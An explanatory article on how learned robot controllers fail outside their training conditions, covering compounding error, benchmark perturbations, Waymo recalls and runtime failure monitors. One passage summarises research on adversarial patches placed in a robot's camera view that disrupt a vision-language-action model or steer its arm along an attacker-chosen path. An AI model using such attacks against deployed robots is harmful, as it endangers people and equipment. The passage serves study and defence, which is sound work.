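# Learned robot controllers outside their training conditions, and how fleet data is used to correct them

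## Learned robot controllers, training distributions and fleets

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a model trained on data to map what a robot senses to what it does next. Policies now control warehouse and factory arms, legged robots and large parts of driverless cars, replacing explicit motions and rules that programmers once had to write. They handle variety that nobody could program for, such as the many shapes a soft parcel can take on a belt. But they become unreliable when conditions differ from those in their training data, and nobody can record every condition in advance. Companies that run a fleet, meaning many robots of the same type, therefore collect recordings from the robots at work and use them to correct the policy.

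### What a policy takes in and puts out

Picture one arm beside a conveyor belt. It has to pick up each parcel and set it down with the shipping label facing a scanner. Several times a second its policy receives images from one or more cameras, a written instruction, and readings of the arm's own joint angles and gripper opening, which engineers call proprioception. It returns a short run of motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write this as

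π( A(t) | o(t) ), where o(t) = [ I(t), ℓ(t), q(t) ] and A(t) = [ a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1) ]

Here, I stands for the images at time t, ℓ for the instruction, q for the joint readings, and A for the next H commands. The policy π gives a probability distribution over sequences of commands because there is often more than one good way to pick up a parcel.

An action chunk is a sequence of commands that a model computes together. Controllers use chunks because large models are too slow to compute each command separately at the rate the motors need. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions. The robot carries out 120 actions a second, so each chunk covers about 133 milliseconds of motion, and the computer can finish the next chunk before the current one runs out. However, the robot is acting on an old camera image. If a parcel slips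 just after the camera takes that image, the rest of the chunk doesn't account for the slip.

Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, runs a policy called Helix on this same job, using a two-armed humanoid instead of a single arm. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes a switch from single-camera to stereo vision, which raised throughput by 60% by the company's own measurements. A later post, *Scaling Helix*, describes adding force readings and a short memory of recent images and body positions. Without the memory, the robot turned parcels over more often than it needed to, because a single frame doesn't record which sides the cameras have already captured. Many failures occur because a policy can respond only to what reaches its inputs.

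Helix is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output motor commands. They hope that what the model learned from the web about padded envelopes, for example, will help the robot handle them. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems that generate the commands directly, which excludes models that only select a ready-made skill from a list.

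Many parcel arms are not controlled by VLAs. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tested a six-jointed arm with eight suction cups in workcells that resemble Amazon's Robin system. The paper's baseline combined a hand-written procedure that proposes places to grip with a learned model that ranks them.

### Copying demonstrations and learning from outcomes

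Most VLAs learn first by behaviour cloning, which is copying demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer stores each camera image with the command the person gave, and training then adjusts the policy until its commands match the person's. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives the penalty for each stored pair as L = (â − a)², where a is the person's command and â the policy's. If the person moved the gripper 4 cm to the left and the policy proposes 3 cm, the penalty is 1; if it proposes 1 cm, the penalty is 9. More demonstrations help. When Figure went from about 10 hours of demonstrations to 60, the time per parcel fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds, and the share of labels facing the scanner rose from 88.2% to 94.4%. The choice of demonstrations seems to matter at least as much. In Figure's earlier trial, a model trained on a curated set with a third less data had 40% better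 throughput. The formula has no penalty for situations that nobody demonstrated, and once an arm has drifted into one, small mistakes can lead to larger ones, an effect known as compounding error.

Reinforcement learning works from outcomes instead. The robot attempts the task, a reward records how well the attempt went, and training makes the actions behind good outcomes more likely. It is hard to tell which actions those were, so a common approach is to train a second model, a value function, to estimate during the attempt how well it will turn out. Suppose the value function estimates a 60% chance of a clean scan, the arm regrips the parcel, and the estimate rises to 80%. The regrip's advantage, or how much better it turned out than expected, is about 20 points. RECAP, a method that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, feeds the advantage to the policy and learns from a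 combination of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of its tasks, which included laundry folding and box assembly, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. But trial and error on real machines takes time and breaks things, so legged robots mostly learn to walk in simulation, where falls do no damage.

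### The training distribution and three ways to leave it

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data a policy learned from. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Siemens team adapted a ready-made VLA to a packing job in a factory in Erlangen, where two arms had to lift a transparent bag of accessories out of a pile and tuck it into a box. The team recorded 2,535 episodes at the factory, about ten hours of data. Of these, 1,401 showed the task under full production conditions, 892 showed simplified versions, and 242 showed recoveries from mistakes such as a failed grasp. Failed grasps were therefore within the range of the data, but recoveries of all kinds made up less than a tenth of the episodes. The operators had also steered the arms into those failures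 on purpose, and the team acknowledges that such failures may differ from the ones the policy causes itself.

Roboticists call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training data cover it thinly or not at all, so being OOD is a matter of degree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), treats thin coverage as a central difficulty. A policy can be nominally inside its training distribution but in a part of it where experience is too sparse to rely on, and with large pretrained models an operator can rarely tell when this happens.

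A robot can leave its training distribution through new inputs, new dynamics or new task demands.

New inputs change what the sensors record but not the correct motion, as when afternoon sun falls across the belt or a courier firm changes the colour of its bags. An ideal policy would carry on as before, but current VLAs remain highly sensitive to lighting, scene context and the appearance of objects, according to Agia. To limit this variation, the Siemens team installed extra light panels and bolted on fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place, but the final success rates still did not meet its expectations.

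New dynamics change how the arm and its load respond to a command, for example when a parcel is heavier than it looks, the belt is slippery or a joint has worn. The camera image may be identical to one in the training data even though the right command is different, so the problem may not show until the arm makes contact. For this reason, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) class an object's mass, friction and fragility as hidden changes in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. Dynamics can also differ between robots without any wear. Figure found that small differences in joint response between robots of the same model, along with differences in sensor calibration, can degrade a policy copied from one robot to another.

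New task demands change the correct action even when the objects look and weigh the same. For example, a supervisor may want fragile parcels put in a separate bin, or a site may adopt a rule that parcels with torn labels go to a person. In more than 1,600 robot trials covering 14 kinds of change, Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often struggled with changed instructions. This is a little surprising, because internet-scale pretraining was supposed to give them the ability to understand language.

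Real changes tend to combine these kinds. Gao and colleagues classify a change as visual if it alters the first images the policy receives, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. A single change can be all three. Replacing boxes with padded envelopes changes both the camera images and the object the gripper must handle. A controller does not always fail outside its training distribution. Figure reports that its stereo model could handle flat envelopes that were not in its training data.

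### Approved conditions and trained conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a company or regulator has approved a system to operate. The term comes from car safety. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces the standard definition, which covers the conditions that engineers designed an automated driving system for, including geography, time of day and certain traffic or road features. The European aviation regulator has since adapted the definition for machine learning.

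*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which people describe in words such as weather, roads and traffic, from the training distribution, which is a statistical property of sensor recordings. An ODD entry such as "daylight, light rain, up to 50 km/h" covers countless possible images and doesn't specify which ones the model learned from.

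The ODD and the training distribution can each extend past the other. Suppose a car's approval includes light rain, but all its rainy recordings come from dark asphalt in one city. A wet concrete road with low sun reflecting off puddles is then inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. Conversely, the company may have trained on thousands of hours of night driving while its approval still ends at dusk, which puts night driving inside the training distribution but outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) allow for both mismatches in theory. Their diagram nevertheless places the training distribution inside the ODD because, they argue, developers generally collect data to represent a domain they specified beforehand. That is a reasonable plan, but an operator still has to check whether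 the data represent the domain.

A model can also fail on inputs well inside both its approved operating conditions and its training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a network that never learned one traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An alarm that fires only on unfamiliar images would miss this failure. Runtime monitors, programs that watch a policy in operation and raise an alarm when failure looks likely, therefore differ in whether they check the approved conditions, the familiarity of the input or the behaviour of the model itself.

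### How much of the robot is one model

Many VLA robots use a single end-to-end policy that maps camera images to motor commands. Others divide the work, as in the hierarchical designs that Kadam and Parsa describe, where one model writes out a subtask or a path and a separately trained model carries it out. In NaVILA, a system for legged robots, a VLA issues movement commands in language, and a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning moves the legs.

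When a single network controls a robot, an operator who sees a bad motion knows which model produced it, but the model may not be the cause. Zhu and colleagues traced a large proportion of their failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects, which retraining on the same views would probably not fix. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record of the missed grasp does not show whether the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the motion came too late.

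Driverless cars divide the work much more widely, among learned parts, detailed maps, hand-written rules and remote staff who help when a car is stuck. If a car stops behind a parked lorry and blocks the street, a network may have classed the lorry as queuing traffic, but the map may also have been wrong about the lane, a rule may have forbidden the car to cross the centre line, or the remote worker may have answered late. Retraining the network helps only if the network was at fault. Agia draws a similar lesson from the industry's experience, that reliability in rare situations comes from mechanisms across the whole system and its development, and that neither a better class of model nor more data is enough alone. The cars' results are also harder to apply to robot arms for this reason, since a better safety record after a software update may owe as much to a new rule or map as to anything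 a model learned from fleet data.

### The cycle of correction

Fleet data is used to correct robot arms and cars in much the same way. Robots run the current model. When the operator detects trouble, the robot stops or hands over to a person. Recordings come back, staff choose and label the useful ones, and engineers retrain the model, test it, release it to the fleet and check that the fault has gone. The industry calls this a data flywheel, and the term now appears in research literature. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) has a section on building one. Running the model and training it remain separate processes. New observations can change an arm's next move without changing the model, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues stress that retrained weights need validation before release.

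## What controllers do when conditions leave their training data

A policy outputs a motor command for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. That command often looks no different from an ordinary one, which makes faults difficult for operators to notice and correct.

### Why a policy always outputs an action

A policy is a function that returns commands for any image of the right size. If a plastic bag blows over the parcel arm's camera, the policy still returns a chunk of commands and the motors carry them out. Behaviour cloning doesn't teach the policy to withhold commands, because the demonstrations include no examples in which it should.

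The arithmetic inside OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, makes this concrete. OpenVLA divides the range of each motion into 256 bins and computes a score for each one. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the score of bin i, and the sum runs over all the bins. With three bins, for moving left, staying put and moving right, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If an unfamiliar image raises the first score to 8, the probability of moving left becomes 99.9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and there is no bin for "none of these".

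Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019) that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the probability of one answer towards 100%. High confidence therefore doesn't establish that an input resembles the training data. The proof doesn't show that a policy will be confident about every odd parcel, because real camera images can't be scaled up without limit.

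Other VLAs, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, start from random numbers and refine them in several passes into an action chunk. Training steers the refinement towards motions like those in the demonstrations, so the result tends to be smooth and plausible even when it is wrong. An engineer can run the model several times on the same image and compare the chunks. If they differ, the scene may be unlike the training data, or half the demonstrators may have gripped this kind of parcel from the left and half from the right.

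### Compounding error

A wrong command also changes what the robot senses next. If the arm stops 1 cm short of a parcel, the next image shows the gripper in a place where no demonstrator put it. The policy is less reliable there, so one error makes another more likely, which is called compounding error.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much harm can result when a policy trained to imitate an expert makes mistakes. The task lasts T steps, and each step is scored from 0, for no harm, to 1, for the worst outcome. ε is the chance that the policy chooses a different command from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If ε(t) is that chance at step t, then ε(1) + … + ε(T) = Tε.

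The chance that the robot has made at least one mistake by step t is at most ε(1) + … + ε(t), which can't exceed Tε. Now assume the worst, that after its first mistake the robot never gets back to a familiar state and pays the full cost of 1 at every step. The extra cost at each step is then at most Tε. Adding this up over T steps gives

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be at most Tε. The additional factor of T comes entirely from the robot's failure to recover.

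If a policy has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving familiar states, its chance of leaving at least once in a 500-step task is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. At ten commands a second, the task lasts 50 seconds. A policy that never recovers spends an average of about 107 steps outside familiar states, counting the rollouts that never leave. If each departure lasts only ten steps, the average is about 5 steps.

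| Steps in the task | Rollouts that leave at least once | Average steps astray, no recovery | Average steps astray, recovery after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 29 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 39% | 107 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 10 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the time spent off course for the policy that recovers and more than triples it for the policy that doesn't. Recovery matters more here than accuracy. Halving the second policy's chance of going off course would cut its 107 steps off course to about 58, while learning to recover within ten steps would cut them to 5.

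More demonstrations of the same kind may not help a controller recover once it leaves its training conditions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a policy to drive in a kart-racing video game, and its performance did not improve as they added laps by the expert, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. Their alternative, DAgger, collects the expert's commands in states that the learner reaches.

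The T² bound describes a worst case, and people arguably read too much into it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the number of demonstrations a policy needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result requires a suitable training penalty, a family of policies that includes the expert's own, and a total reward that stays within a fixed range. It is hard to check whether a large VLA and a human operator meet those conditions.

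Robot commands are continuous, which makes counting mistakes a poor measure of error. If the expert moves the gripper 3 cm and the policy moves it 3.001 cm, that is a mistake by Ross and Bagnell's count, and so is nearly every step of a real arm. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured error as a distance instead. They studied stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away by itself, with a smooth expert who always responds to the same state in the same way. They proved that even under these favorable conditions, some tasks defeat any smooth, non-random policy that responds only to the current state. Its errors in operation exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

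A steady expert rarely strays, so the demonstrations contain little information about which way to correct a deviation. If a policy corrects in the wrong direction, the deviation grows with each correction. A 0.1 mm deviation that grows by 1% per step reaches about 14 mm after 500 steps, enough to miss the edge of an envelope.

The proof does not apply to policies that use a history of observations or whose randomness varies sharply from state to state, or when the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these exceptions help explain why action chunks work so well in practice. During a chunk, the policy can't respond to its own small deviations, so it can't amplify them.

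### What the failures look like

Agia separates erratic failures from failures of task progression. In an erratic failure, the policy's successive plans are inconsistent with each other. In a failure of task progression, the task doesn't advance but the motion may look sensible, so someone watching the arm would notice it later than an erratic failure.

A controller outside its training conditions may continue smoothly after a failed step, as if the step had succeeded. For example, the gripper closes beside a parcel, but the arm still moves to the scanner and opens the gripper there. Joint readings alone may not reveal the problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out in the *Physical AI* survey, a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. The record of such a rollout can look much like a success until someone checks for the parcel.

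A robot can also freeze. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes one cause, called the inertia problem. In recordings of human driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. A policy can learn from this to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too often and has trouble setting off again. Robot arms can learn a similar habit from operators who pause to think. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that some earlier types of policy often got stuck in physical trials unless the team removed those pauses from the data.

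Jitter comes from switching between two good plans. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a parcel, and half the demonstrators went 3 cm to its left while half went 3 cm to its right. A policy that outputs a single command under the squared penalty minimizes its average penalty by aiming for the middle (9, against 18 for either side), so it drives into the bottle. A policy that outputs a distribution can represent both routes, but it may choose left in one prediction and right in the next, so the arm shakes in front of the bottle and makes no progress. Chi and colleagues predict a sequence of actions at a time partly to keep the robot on one route, though it can still switch between sequences.

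Repeated failed attempts have a simpler cause. If the gripper slides off a glossy bag without moving it, the next camera image is almost the same as the one before the attempt, so a policy without memory makes almost the same attempt again. Retrying is often right, and a second grasp may well succeed, but the current image doesn't show whether this is the second attempt or the twentieth. Gao and colleagues note in the same survey that working out how far a task has got requires its history and a definition of when it is finished.

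Finally, the robot may competently do a familiar task instead of the one it was instructed to do. For example, the supervisor may type "put the red envelope in the left bin," and the arm may grasp and move the envelope flawlessly but put it by the scanner as usual. Researchers repeatedly find this failure when they deliberately change the test conditions.

### Perturbation tests of VLAs

LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks from 2023, became a standard test for VLAs. Developers usually train a model on about 50 demonstrations of each task and test it on the same tasks, with the same objects and only slightly different starting positions. By 2025 the leading models succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. Since the test differs so little from the training data, a model could reach such a score by memorising where to move.

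*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with changed objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the ordinary test fell as low as 0%. The arm still made the grasping motion when the team replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, and its motion stayed the same when they replaced the instruction with garbled text.

Moving objects to new places or asking for a different task caused most of the collapse in performance, while changing an object's appearance or rewording the same request caused much less. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to reach for a particular spot.

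*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors across about 10,000 test tasks: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the image. Modest changes in viewpoint or starting posture reduced some models' success rates from 95% to below 30%. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, succeeded in about 93% of tasks with a new background and 89% with new lighting, but in only about 56% with a new viewpoint and 32% with a new starting posture.

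The posture result fits the compounding-error explanation. A new starting posture puts the arm somewhere no demonstrator took it, so the policy has to return to a demonstrated path, without examples to follow, before it can begin the task. Changing the background doesn't move the arm off those paths.

Changing the instruction had little effect on many models. Fei and colleagues found that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether, and some did about as well when it was blank. This is probably because the picture is enough to identify the task in many LIBERO scenes, so a model can keep its training loss low without using the words. Scoring well on reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that a robot understands them. A better test is to ask for two different tasks in the same scene and see whether the motion changes.

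A third study, *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025), applied 17 kinds of disturbance to observations, surroundings, instructions and the robot's own actions. Disturbances to actions did the most harm. Methods that made models more robust to visual changes did not help with the other kinds, so training a policy on images from every hour of the day may not help it handle a worn joint.

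These tests measure sensitivity to controlled changes, not how often a fleet fails. The researchers ran them in simulation and chose the size of each change, and nobody knows how often a camera on a working fleet shifts by the same amount. Models trained on 50 demonstrations per task may also memorise more than a policy trained on years of varied recordings. The direction of the results is still credible, because Gao, Belkhale and colleagues found a similar weakness when they changed the instructions given to physical arms. An operator can learn very little about either sensitivity to such changes or fleet failure rates from a score on an unmodified benchmark.

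### Inputs that someone chose to cause failure

Lighting changes and crumpled bags can make a policy fail by accident, but a person might cause a failure deliberately by searching for the input that does the most damage. Researchers call this an adversarial input.

Deliberate changes can move a score far more than random noise of the same size because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a tiny change to any one of them moves the score for "left" up or down by 0.0001. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If someone chooses every change to push the score in the same direction, it moves by about 15. In the three-bin example, a rise of 6 was enough to take "left" from 67% to 99.9%. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows why a policy can tolerate a lot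 of random noise and still fail on a small, deliberate change.

Changing a small part of the image can be enough to make a controller fail. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view. The patch reduced task success by up to 100% in simulation, and the team also demonstrated the attack on a physical robot. Some patches disrupted the robot's motion, while others steered the arm along a path the attacker had chosen.

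Operators cannot infer from a controller's average success rate under random changes how badly it could fail under a deliberate one. Attackers can also repeat an attack, and if every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, an input that causes one robot to make an error will probably do the same to many others.

### Recognising a hazard is not enough

Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, suggest that a robot can recognise trouble and still be unsafe.

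On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* gives the location as San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA describes the defect more bluntly than Waymo, saying that on higher-speed roads the software may let a car slow and then drive into standing water.

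The car detected the flood but did not respond correctly, so a better flood detector might not have helped. The filing leaves the space for the cause blank, and the fault could lie in a learned model, a hand-written rule or the way the software weighed one risk against another. Any of these could make a car respond to deep water with caution instead of stopping. Poor weighing of risks is a real possibility because Waymo's later filing on freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists giving undue priority to other hazards as one explanation for cars entering the zones.

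On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This first response narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. It did not require the software to handle water any better.

The second recall, 26E087, concerns a Waymo car that obeyed a police officer's signal to stop at a junction on 8 May 2026, where officers were directing traffic by hand. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's account of the filing, gives this sequence. A shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual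 traffic control*, also says that the car followed an officer's directions and that the collision came after something obstructed the officer.

In this case, the view may have been ordinary at the moment of the mistake, since a clear junction is among the most familiar scenes in driving. An officer had told the car to wait, but that was a few seconds earlier and the current image no longer showed it. A human driver would have kept waiting because the order still stood. The software may have kept no record of the order, or given it too little weight, and the published accounts don't settle which. Either way, the familiarity of the current image would have been the wrong thing to check. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the same pattern with school buses, where cars stopped correctly and then set off too early.

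Waymo began rolling out a software update for hand signals in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, almost six months after the crash, according to AutoSpies. The recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That figure is the number of vehicles that ran the affected software, not a measure of how often they made the mistake.

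### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

The LIBERO-Plus results show that unfamiliarity and failure are only loosely linked. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in about 93% of attempts with new backgrounds, and it failed in about 3% of attempts on the ordinary LIBERO test, where almost everything is familiar.

The balance between the two depends on how common each situation is. Suppose the parcel arm makes 1,000 attempts, 900 with familiar parcels and 100 with unfamiliar ones. If it succeeds with 95% of the familiar parcels and 70% of the unfamiliar ones, it fails with 45 familiar parcels and 30 unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar parcel is six times as likely to cause a failure, but most failures still involve familiar parcels.

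An alarm that identifies unfamiliar parcels perfectly would alert the operator 100 times. It would catch 30 of the 75 failures, miss the other 45, and interrupt 70 attempts that would have succeeded.

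## Detecting trouble while the robot runs

An alarm for unfamiliar parcels would miss most of the failures in that example, so an operator needs one that responds to failure itself. An engineer picks a signal that tends to change when a rollout goes wrong, turns it into a single number called a score, and sets a threshold above which the alarm goes off. The engineer then measures how many failures the alarm catches, how early, and how often it interrupts a rollout that would have succeeded.

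The choice of signal depends partly on whether the operator has recordings of failures. Operators of a new robot have few, and staging failures takes time and can damage equipment.

### Distance from the training data

Before a VLA outputs a command, it converts the camera image into long lists of numbers called features. If the features of the current image lie far from those of the training images, the policy is probably in unfamiliar conditions. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure this distance at the last layer, just before the features become motor commands:

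d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f stands for the current features, μ for their average over the training data, and d for the Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently and both average 10. The first typically varies by 2 and the second by 0.5. If both are now 12, the first adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score, while the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16 because it rarely strays that far from its average.

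The model has separate features for each command in a chunk, so the team computes a distance for each and uses the largest. Policies such as π0 start from random numbers, and different numbers would change the features even if the image stayed the same. The team therefore uses the same random numbers every time it computes the score.

This signal needs no recorded failures, only a pass over the developer's fine-tuning data. The pass took about an hour for one task, but a customer running someone else's policy may not have the data.

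### Disagreement between plans, and lack of progress

Many VLAs compute more commands than the robot carries out before they plan again. If a policy computes 20 commands and the robot carries out the first 10, the other 10 cover the same moments as the start of the next plan. When a rollout is going well, the two plans usually agree where they overlap.

Sentinel, a monitor in Agia's dissertation, uses disagreement between plans to detect erratic failures. One of its two parts, STAC, draws many possible chunks each time the policy plans and compares the old set with the new one over the overlap. A common way to compare them is the maximum mean discrepancy:

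MMD² = (average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

The score is zero if the two sets of samples have the same distribution and grows as their distributions move apart. If half the samples in each set pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, the score stays low. But when the robot commits to the left, the new samples all go left and the score jumps, although nothing is wrong. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this causes some of STAC's false alarms.

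Sampling is also slow. The original STAC drew 256 samples. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that drawing even 10 samples instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and its variant π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

VLA-FAIL has a cheaper version, action chunk consistency, which compares only the single plan the robot was following with the single plan that replaces it. For each direction of motion, the raw score is

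(average distance between the old and new plans) ÷ (range of the new plan's motion)

with both measured over the overlap. The monitor averages this over three directions. Dividing by the range makes a small mismatch count for more in a slow, precise motion than in a fast swing.

For example, the old plan might put the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm over the next three steps, while the new plan puts it at 13, 14 and 15 cm. The plans differ by 3 cm at each step and the new motion spans 2 cm, so the raw score in this direction is 1.5. A robot can have a good reason to change its plan once, so the monitor smooths the score, keeping 90% of the previous value and adding 10% of the new one. A single disagreement of this size raises the smoothed score from 0 to 0.15, and ten in a row raise it to about 1.

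Neither comparison detects the failure when an arm moves smoothly to the scanner without holding anything, because its plans agree throughout. Sentinel's other part gives video of the rollout to a vision-language model and asks it about the task's progress. This part needs no recorded failures either. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that such models are slow and tend to detect a failure only once it has fully developed. The delay is a serious problem if a parcel is slipping, but it matters much less if the robot has frozen and will stay frozen.

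### Learning from recorded failures

An operator who does have recordings of failures can train a monitor on them. Gu and colleagues use a probe, a small network that reads the policy's hidden state (its internal features) and estimates whether the rollout is failing. In the simpler of their two designs, the score at step t is a running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e(1))) + σ(g(e(2))) + … + σ(g(e(t)))

Here e is the hidden state, g is the two-layer probe, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. If each ordinary step adds 0.1, the total is 5 after 50 steps. Ten more ordinary steps would raise it to 6, but ten suspicious steps at 0.9 each would raise it to 14.

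The probe trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each planning step. People only need to label each rollout as a success or failure, without marking when things went wrong.

Those coarse labels cause a problem, though. If an arm picks up a carrot perfectly and then drops it beside the bowl, the training penalty treats the good grasp as part of a failure. Park and colleagues instead compare the most suspicious moment of a failed rollout with the most suspicious moment of a successful one:

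penalty = max(0, m − peak(failed) + peak(successful))

The margin m is the desired gap between the two peaks. With a margin of 0.5 and peaks of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.2. A second penalty treats the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

### Predicting the result of an action

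A robot's current state can look fine just before its arm does something harmful. For instance, the gripper may be well placed above a box while the next commands would push the gripper into the box's edge. A monitor could detect this with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, first train a detector that compresses the current image into a short list of numbers, z, and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1. In successful rollouts, its target is 0 throughout. In failed ones, the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so the early part counts as less risky without anyone marking when the failure began. They then train a predictor that estimates how the next H commands, A(t), will change z:

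ẑ(t+H) = z(t) + Δ(z(t), A(t))

In practice, the predictor also receives more detailed image features. The detector then applies its risk formula to the predicted state as well as the current one, and the monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. ReAP predicts only a short list of numbers, so it doesn't have to generate an image of the future.

Liu and colleagues describe two similar monitors from the same year. Foresight detects failures from a world model's features, while ContactGuard scores the predicted state after contact. An earlier system, Sirius-Fleet, used a visual world model to determine when robots in a fleet should get human help.

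A predictor's forecasts can go wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy. For example, a predictor trained only on rigid boxes may wrongly forecast a firm grip on a soft bag.

| Signal | Example | Needs recorded failures? | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training features | VLA-FAIL | No | Failures in familiar conditions |
| Disagreement between plans | VLA-FAIL, Sentinel | No | Smooth, consistent mistakes |
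| Progress check on video | Sentinel | No | Failures that develop quickly |
| Probe on hidden states | SAFE | Yes | Failures unlike the recorded ones |
| Predicted result of an action | ReAP | Yes | Results that the world model gets wrong |

Not needing failure data is probably less of an advantage once a fleet is in service. A fleet with 50,000 rollouts a day and a 1% failure rate produces 500 failures daily, whereas Gu and colleagues had 30 per task on their physical robot. But someone still has to identify which rollouts failed.

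### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that here uses only successful rollouts. For example, an engineer might collect 99 successful rollouts, record the highest score from each, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores.

Now the robot completes one more successful rollout under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, so its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The rollout causes a false alarm only if its peak takes one of the top five places, above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

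More generally, with n calibration rollouts and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 rollouts and α = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. With 18 rollouts, k would be 19, but there are only 18 peaks. The engineer therefore needs at least 19 successful rollouts for a 5% guarantee, and at least 199 for a 0.5% guarantee.

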